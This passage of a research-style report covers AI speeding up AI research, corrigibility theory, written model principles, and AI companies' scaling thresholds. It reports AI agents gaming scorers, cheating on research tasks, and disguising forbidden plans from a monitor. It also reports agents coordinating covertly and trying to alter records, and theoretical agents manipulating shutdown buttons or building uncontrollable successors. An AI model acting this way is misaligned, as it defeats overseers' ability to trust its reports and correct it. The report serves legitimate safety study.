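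METR disclosed two other weaknesses in the process. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

News reports have tended to broaden the finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks, which a program can usually score, and how far it applies to other kinds of work is uncertain. Scores on many of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes further progress hard to measure.

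### What a doubling would mean for researchers

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The estimate has three steps:

1. Models improve because of better software and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra progress. Software must therefore improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.
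2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and σ is 1, making software progress twice as fast with the same compute takes four times the labour, and making it three times as fast takes nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, the figure today may be around 10 times.

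Cotra means by this that researchers work as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside. That would be worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

The result fits well with informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff reported, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Given the 2025 trial, a poll is weak support for an estimate of this kind.

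Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the doubling. With METR's estimate of 1.4 times instead, the first step gives software progress 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and the second gives 2.6 to 3.2 times as much labour. That is still a very large effect, but more like the effect of good tools than a change in the kind of research being done.

If σ is well below 1, AI labour alone could not make software improve three times as fast. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, for example, no amount of extra labour can more than double research effort. So if METR is right about both the pace and its cause, that is some evidence that compute limits research less than the more pessimistic estimates imply. The evidence is weaker if Anthropic was also giving its researchers more compute.

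### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

A company can double its pace of AI progress without that pace continuing to rise. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or compute. Anthropic has been adding both, so its acceleration does not by itself meet this definition.

Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute it takes to train a model of a given ability, rises by 1%. This affects the speed of further improvement in two ways:

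- **Directly.** Past discoveries can make the next one easier or harder to find. In most fields that economists have studied, this elasticity is well below 1.
- **Through AI.** Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models find more improvements. The strength of this route is the elasticity of capabilities to efficiency multiplied by the elasticity of improvements to capabilities.

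Acceleration sustains itself if the two effects add up to more than 1. Efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate when a 1% higher level brings exactly 1% more improvement, and the growth rate rises when it brings more than that.

Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.5. The route through AI then has to contribute more than 0.5. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5%, a 1% gain in capabilities has to speed up further improvement by more than 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show that one weak step can stop the loop. Even if capable models were excellent researchers, that would not help much if better algorithms barely made models more capable.

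The earlier growth model is a special case of this condition. If AI did all the research and effective labour rose in proportion to software quality, the direct elasticity would be 1 − β and the route through AI would add λ. Their sum exceeds 1 when λ is greater than β, which is equivalent to r > 1. The general condition also applies while people still do part of the research, so it can be compared with present data.

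Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from engineers' reported speedups that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared.

The gains compound, so the gap between 9% and 15% a point widens with each point. Research productivity doubles every eight points at 9% and every five at 15%. After ten points, researchers would be about 2.4 times as productive at the lower rate and 4 times as productive at the higher one.

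The 9% comes from reported speedups, so it has the same weakness as the staff polls. If engineers who report a fourfold gain have only doubled their output, the 9% shrinks to a little over 4%, and the threshold is much further away. The 9% could also be too low. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return has been rising lately, so an average since the launch of coding agents may understate what the newest models add. They published in September 2026, before METR's assessment, and call their calculation rough.

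On their numbers, the loop would have to become about two-thirds stronger to sustain itself. Naam estimated that it would have to become five to ten times as strong. By both estimates the loop does not yet sustain itself, but they imply very different amounts of warning. A gap of two-thirds could close within a few model generations if the return keeps rising, while a tenfold gap might never close.

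Crossing the threshold would not guarantee an intelligence explosion either, because the elasticities can fall again as experiments, data or human judgment become scarce. The acceleration would then be brief.

### What researchers expect

The Anthropic employees METR interviewed disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI. One said that researchers used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more of them. According to METR, AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers described "signs of life", meaning early results suggesting that it could soon.

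Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis, so readers have to take this finding largely on trust. A bottleneck that tightens gradually, as a shortage of experimental compute might, could also be hard to notice within a year.

The companies expect the trend to continue. Anthropic describes a future in which progress stalls, either because more compute and data cannot produce good research judgment or because chips and electricity run short, but it does not consider this likely. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The 2028 date is a target rather than a forecast, but OpenAI has already met one of its targets in this area.

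Outside forecasters have moved their dates earlier. The writer Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The trend began at under 1% in February 2026, so it covers only a short period, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that none of the possible bottlenecks takes hold.

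The best-known forecast to compare with events is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent soon afterwards. Many readers thought this was far too fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that a twofold speedup in late 2026 puts actual progress several months ahead of the scenario. Cotra similarly thinks METR's finding suggests shorter timelines than the scenario's own team has projected.

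Some more cautious forecasts have been less accurate. Ryan Greenblatt, whose model of research Tadepalli used, expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected much acceleration either.

How accurate *AI 2027* has been so far depends on which of METR's estimates of the acceleration is right. If it is about 2 times, it has already exceeded what the scenario predicted. If it is 1.4 times, Greenblatt's forecast was only slightly too low, and if AI caused 80% of that acceleration, its contribution of about 0.3 would match the top of Greenblatt's range. The scenario's most important predictions, that AI will do the research by itself and that progress will then far outpace human understanding, are about 2027 and later.

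## Safeguards built into the systems themselves

When people have less time to correct AI systems, it matters more how those systems behave without correction and how they respond to it. A developer could try to give a system good goals that never change, remove its reasons to resist shutdown, leave it unsure of what people want, or train it on written principles. Developers have also begun to use AI systems to search for better methods. In an intelligence explosion, any of these safeguards would have to carry over to successors that people did not build.

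### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky used the name "Friendly AI" in 2001 for AI that is benevolent and stays so as it improves. His book on the subject was about how to design a system's goals, not which goals to choose, as Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI* explains. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, took up the choice as well and divided the work into three problems:

- keeping a precisely specified goal fixed while the system modifies itself
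- choosing something good for the system to do
- finding a way to specify goals that does not automatically wipe out humanity.

He thought specification was the hardest. An AI rewarded whenever a user presses a button might fill the solar system with ever larger numbers representing its total reward. An AI trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

Yudkowsky's proposal for choosing an AI's goal starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and to act only where those wishes agreed. If the wishes were too contradictory or too hard to predict, a young Friendly AI would call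 a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

Even a design for a benevolent machine therefore relied on people who could step in early on. The design also left its central step unspecified. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI takes what it knows about Fred, does "something complicated" and produces Fred's real wish, and that nobody could write this procedure as an ordinary program. The AI would have to learn it, and if it learned the procedure wrongly, the error could last as long as a correct version would.

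### Keeping a goal stable through self-modification

The stability problem turned out to be harder than Yudkowsky suggested in 2004, when he called it "relatively straightforward" in theory. This is true even for an idealised agent that acts only when it can prove that an action serves its goal.

Suppose this agent tries to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it must conclude that whatever the successor proves is true. If both reason from the same axioms, the agent must trust its own method of proof in general. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. A consistent system of axioms can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements that the system can already prove. The agent would have to work through the successor's proofs in advance, which defeats the purpose of building something more capable.

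This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes it as a problem of trust between an agent and the long line of similar or better versions that may follow it. The agent could avoid this by giving its successor weaker axioms, which it can show to be sound. But then each generation can prove less than the one before, and a long enough line of successors runs out of things it can prove.

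The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, made this a research topic. Its *New report* (2015) introduced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about improved versions of itself. Such an agent cannot predict exactly what a more intelligent successor will do, so it needs general grounds for trusting the successor.

Language models do not prove that their actions serve a goal, so the Löbian obstacle does not apply to them directly. They also have no precisely written goal to preserve. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay lists probabilistic self-modification without a fixed target, as in directed evolution, among several comparatively easy ways to wipe out humanity. Training a neural network differs from evolution, but it does not guarantee a fixed goal either.

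### Corrigibility

Developers who cannot guarantee good goals might settle for a system that lets people fix bad ones. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite the usual reasons to resist it. At a minimum, a corrigible system would:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or switch it off
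- not manipulate or deceive its programmers
- repair broken safety measures, or at least report them
- keep itself correctable as it changes, and build only other corrigible systems.

Soares and colleagues wanted a system that never had an incentive to deceive people or block its off switch. They rejected the obvious approach of giving the system its normal goal and adding penalties for those behaviors. The system would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would search for methods that the definition of deception left out. They compared the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

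Researchers have studied a small version of the problem of building safeguards into AI systems, called the shutdown problem. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes it as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

These requirements conflict. Suppose an agent expects 100 points from finishing its work. If shutting down on command earns it 50 points, it has a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button. If shutting down earns it 150, it has a reason to get people to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

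Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper, had suggested a method called utility indifference, which makes the two outcomes equally valuable to the agent. At shutdown, the agent is compensated for all the utility it expected to gain by continuing. It then has no reason to give up even a little utility to make a press of the shutdown button more or less likely. Soares and colleagues proved this for a version of the method, then found two ways the method fails.

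One is a kind of wishful thinking. Suppose an agent earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent earns 10. Because the compensation for being shut down equals what the agent expects when the button isn't pressed, it would also rise to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, since it then gets 10 points however the coin lands. In a more realistic setting, an agent might arrange to be shut down after every disappointing result, for instance by doing damage until someone pressed the button.

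The other failure concerns successors. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the software for heavy machines on a building site. Making the machines halt at a shutdown command would take a little extra work. The compensation covers everything the agent would lose at shutdown, including any penalty for machines that keep running, so the agent gains nothing by making them stop. They proved that it would not give up anything, however small, to keep its creations under control. Similarly, an AI that writes the training code for its successor could shut down whenever people asked and still build a successor that did not.

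Researchers have since proposed designs that avoid this. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent with an incentive to protect the part of its reward function that encodes the shutdown behaviour, so that its successors inherit that part. The result depends on several conditions, including physical precautions in the agent's construction.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet all of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every situation in a broad class, including ones where the agent can tamper with its own reward. It proposes using several rewards in strict order of priority, so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss of safety. The proof need not conflict with the 2019 result, because the 2019 design is meant to work only under its stated conditions.

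*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. If such a system became dangerously capable, it would probably switch itself off, which would alert its developers. It might also manipulate people into shutting it down, though Goldstein and Robinson argue that developers can overcome this problem. The design is less suited to a long line of successors, since a system whose only goal is its own shutdown has no obvious reason to influence its successor's goals.

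All of these designs assume that a system will pursue exactly the reward its developers choose, which training does not guarantee.

### The off-switch game

A system might also accept shutdown because it treats a person's decision as useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

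Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which case holds:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

Deferring is 6 points better than the next best choice, so the robot doesn't need a special rule to keep its off switch. It keeps the switch because, like a doctor waiting for a test result, it could learn something that changes the best action.

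The robot's incentive to defer depends on its uncertainty and on the person's judgment. If the robot is certain the action is worth +10, acting and deferring are both worth 10, so the incentive is zero. If the person also makes mistakes, deferring becomes worse than acting. The table shows how many mistakes this takes, assuming the person is equally likely to err in either case.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
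|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | any error |

In the top row, a robot that stops deferring switches itself off. In the other rows, it goes ahead without permission. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that going ahead is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

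Developers could keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but this would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot can learn what the person wants only by waiting for the person to decide. If it had other ways to find out, it might disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

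These limits matter more with each generation of systems. A successor will usually have more data about what people want, and so be more certain about it. It may also judge, correctly, that people make more mistakes than it does. Both changes weaken its reason to accept correction, so that reason is weakest when the system is most capable.

A more certain system would do little harm if it were right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed what happens when a programming error makes such a system wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general approach behind the off-switch game.

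In Carey's example, the system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and each is equally likely, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty system then calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Because both are more than 1, it takes the risky action whatever the person says about θ.

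In 5% of cases, the system has the error and θ is 1, and people lose 50 points each time. That is an average loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the maximum gain of 2 in this game. An off switch does not help if the faulty system decides for itself whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code the system to always obey the switch, people can get an average of 0.9 points by asking for the safe action and shutting down any system that refuses. That protection disappears if the faulty system can avoid the situations in which the switch works.

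Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown order is a flaw in a system or a desirable feature. If the system understands people's interests better than they do, ignoring the order helps them. But from the outside, people cannot easily distinguish that system from a faulty one that is just as confident, and they need an off switch mainly for the faulty one.

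Carey therefore wants the switch to depend on as little as possible. A small, simple module would watch for shutdown commands and override everything else. Programmers could check its code rigorously, and people could inspect it in every new generation far more easily than a whole system of values. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thought researchers could probably describe such a system but did not supply one. The incentive to keep the module would also have to survive errors elsewhere in the system.

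### Written principles

Companies write down how a language model should behave and train it to comply, rather than building it around an explicit formula for what people want.

Anthropic calls its written principles for Claude a constitution. In the training method it introduced in 2022, a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a written principle and rewrites it, and the company trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 puts support for human oversight ahead of the model's other values for the current period of AI development. Under it, Claude may object openly to an instruction, but it should not lie, sabotage its work or resist shutdown or retraining.

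OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, first published in 2024, which ranks instructions by who gives them. OpenAI's rules come before those of a business that builds a product on the model, and the business's rules come before a user's requests.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, THE Journal reported that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to guide development with a revised version from 2027.

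These rankings resemble the strictly ordered rewards in *Core Safety Values* but are weaker in practice. The paper's mathematical agent puts safety first by definition, whereas training a model on a document only makes it more likely to do so.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how much training improves a model's behaviour. It compared the released Claude Opus 4.8 with an early version that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's training for good behaviour. An automated audit put each model into difficult simulated situations to test whether it would deceive people, flatter them, seek power or fail in seven other ways. The released model's score was 72% of the way from the early version's score to a perfect one, so training clearly helped but did not fix everything. The audit deliberately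 provokes bad behaviour, so its scores don't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

In the same study, agents running on Opus 4.8 worked on making smaller models safer, under explicit rules against using test data or copying a stronger model's answers. A monitor reviewed 1,601 of their attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope that random variation would raise the score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated the test, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group.

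None of the confirmed cheats became a reported result. But the monitor, which was also Opus 4.8, could count only the cheating it recognised. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its written reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

Even a cheating rate of 2.4% would produce about 240 cases a day at a company whose AI agents made 10,000 research attempts daily. Groups of agents may also behave worse than individual ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a study in which teams of AI agents found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents.

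The agents that broke into Hugging Face were a large group too. Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents security tests to complete in isolation. OpenAI's written principles did not prevent the agents from setting up a makeshift message board, coordinating their work through it and trying to alter the records of what they had done.

Unlike goals that exist only in a network's weights, written principles can stay the same for every generation, and people can compare each new model's behaviour with them. But models can still interpret the same text differently. If one generation takes a slightly loose view of what counts as undermining oversight and then grades its successor's answers, it will reward the successor for taking the same view or a looser one. People could detect this drift by grading a sample of the answers themselves, but only if they kept doing so and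 were still able to judge the answers.

### AI systems that do safety research

None of these methods is reliable enough yet, so developers hope that AI can find better ones. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that tested whether AI could do this for weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model well when its only teacher is a much weaker model. This is close to the problem that AI-built successors raise, with the weak teacher standing in for people and the capable student for an AI that surpasses them.

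In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, a teacher and a student with about eight times as many weights. The student's main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. A training method's score was the share of the performance gap it recovered, from 0 if the student did no better than its teacher to 1 if it did as well as a student trained on the correct answers.

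Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague suggestion about where to start, and the agents shared code and findings. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and sent their predictions to a separate program that returned only a score. After five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000, their best method reached 0.97.

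The comparison favored the agents, which were free to invent new methods and had far more working time, while the people adjusted existing ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked and see the score each time, which let them tune their methods to the test. Even so, they recovered almost the whole gap on a problem where the standard methods did badly.

The agents did much worse without the starting suggestions. They soon settled on similar ideas and recovered less than three times as much of the gap as the two researchers. A fixed sequence of research steps also made them worse, because it stopped them from trying a small experiment before committing to a large one.

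The methods had mixed results elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse at coding. The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system. The method improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

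Anthropic's summary describes this trial as a test of the most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report in their technical account that the method tested had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, while the best had scored 0.97. One good result therefore failed to transfer, but the trial did not test whether the best one would. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of drawing out the larger model's knowledge was too simple.

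The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. One ignored the teacher and used the most common answer to each mathematics question, which was usually right. Others ran the code they were supposed to judge. Some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers were able to detect and exclude the cheating, partly because the methods were still simple enough for people to understand. Anthropic warns that later systems might produce an "alien science" that people cannot check.

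Chen and colleagues tested a situation closer to an intelligence explosion, in which a weaker Claude model improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for the early version of Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full training.

This is encouraging, but the stronger model scored only slightly higher than the weaker one on a general index of ability, 158 to 156, and had already had some training for good behaviour. Sonnet 5 chose its solutions by their scores on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, so that figure may make the result look better than it is. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would last through the heavy reinforcement learning that companies use to make models more capable.

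If such improvements do not last, each new generation will need safety training again, and that training will depend on tests that can reveal the new model's faults. Chen and colleagues expect those tests to become slower. Their agents could train a small model in about 30 minutes and try hundreds of ideas, but some faults may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. They worry that safety research could then progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. Agents also cannot work on a fault that nobody has built a test for, and a more capable model may have faults that earlier models did not.

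## Capability thresholds and risk reports inside AI companies

Training does not yet make models reliably safe, so the leading AI companies have also written rules for their own conduct. Each company lists abilities it considers dangerous and states what it will do when a model acquires them. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" and has revised it many times since the first version in September 2023.

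### How a threshold works

A policy of this kind has four steps:

1. The company names an ability that could lead to severe harm, such as helping people make biological weapons or automating AI research.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which its usual protections would no longer be enough.
3. It tests its models to see whether any of them has reached the threshold or is getting close.
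4. If one has, the company adds the protections it promised, or stops.

Anthropic modelled the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on the safety levels of biology laboratories, where more dangerous organisms require stricter precautions. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2024, puts chess programs at the lowest level. Under the policy as it stood in 2025, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the stricter protections were already in place.

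Companies make these decisions in advance because a company with a finished model to sell has a strong reason to conclude that the model is safe.

AI research fits the scheme awkwardly. If a model can help make a biological weapon, its developer can train it to refuse and can filter users' requests. But filtering customers' requests doesn't restrict the developer, who is the most important user of a model that can speed up AI research. The speedup also depends on the company, since the same model will achieve more with more chips and better tools, so a test of the model alone can't show how fast research will go.

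### Three companies' thresholds for AI research

The table shows the thresholds for AI research that Anthropic had in July 2026 and those that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress at twice its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of AI | "High": a model that helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. "Critical": fully automated AI research | AI progress about twice as fast as in 2020–2024 because of AI, or a model that can do the work of any AI research team at Google at similar cost |
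| Evidence | Task tests, benchmark trends, staff surveys and forecasts | Automated tests and closer studies by experts | Tests with alert levels meant to give early warning |
| What follows | Closer monitoring of AI development, security and alignment work, and reports on progress | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development until the company has defined adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a written safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
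| Who decides | The company, with a trust that can request outside review | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |

OpenAI's Critical threshold is the only one in the table with a promise to halt, and it is much higher than the others. OpenAI would consider it reached if there were a superhuman AI research scientist, or if a new generation of models arrived in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasted for several months.

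The second sign could come late. In the earlier example of an accelerating loop, progress reaches twice its starting pace after about 10 months, five times after about 15 months and ten times after about 17 months. A company that took three months to confirm a fivefold pace would already be past tenfold. The development of a superhuman AI research scientist could be an earlier sign, but someone would have to decide when a system qualified as one.

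### How Anthropic changed its wording

Anthropic divided its threshold for AI research into two levels in March 2025, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI systems. Once a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

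On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but said that ruling out that level was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which set the threshold at AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April Anthropic said it meant the first. It described the change as a clarification, but doubling the pace takes much more than doubling productivity.

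By version 3.4, which took effect in July, the comparison had changed again. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic now compares its pace with both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The second baseline makes the threshold harder to reach than an average over earlier years would. The standard for automation has risen too, from replacing entry-level researchers to replacing all of the company's research staff.

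Anthropic also loosened the consequences. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people would be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He responded that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. That is a fair description of the old policy, but it means outsiders could never safely treat the policy as a promise.

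Oversight has become somewhat tighter. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, in which it estimates the danger from all its deployed models, and it has expanded the channels for employees to report possible violations. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval.

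### The February report

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level AI researcher, and that AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields. The model had already passed most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

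In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that this evidence did not adequately support the claim. Much of the criticism concerned the survey's main question, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 1%.

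Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic then asked those five what they had meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. The wording could also have influenced the result, since part of the survey was about abilities "we don't expect to see".

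METR's most important objection, which would apply even to a perfect survey, is that AI does not have to replace researchers to be dangerous in the way Anthropic feared. Progress could still become dramatically faster if AI did all the programming, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. Public use provides good evidence, but a company cannot have that evidence when deciding whether to release a model, and never gets it for a model it keeps to itself. By the time METR finished its review in late April, Anthropic had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the February report did not cover.

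METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also asked Anthropic to report measures that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of its algorithms over time.

### The August report and the doubling

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models up to 15 July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis of the document for security specialists, says that Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence. Anthropic's best task-based tests were no longer informative because the models did too well on them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

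METR read an unredacted version and thought the public one understated the acceleration. It calculated that the private figures implied progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. At that rate, a year brings about 23.6 months of progress at the old pace, just short of the two years that count as a doubling.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

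Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish a 1.97-fold increase from a doubling. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace in October was about twice the earlier pace, but considered anything from about 1.3 to 3 times plausible. A company could act once a doubling was plausible, in which case Anthropic would have had to act by July. It could also wait until a doubling was likely, which would mean fewer false alarms but a later warning.

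The question soon became less important. On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra judged a few days later that it already had. On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day it said in a securities filing that the company had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

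Zinner could find no separate announcement from Anthropic at the time. The filing does not specify which future models will bring the expected acceleration, how large it will be or when it will come.

Anthropic's plan for this stage includes what it calls "eyes on everything", which would record critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by both employees and AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models are aligned. The plan also called for an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's protections) that would do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this method as completed on 6 October, almost three months before the target.

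These measures could make faults easier to find, but none requires Anthropic to slow its research. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has separately adopted a 14-day wait before a new model can work on its successor.

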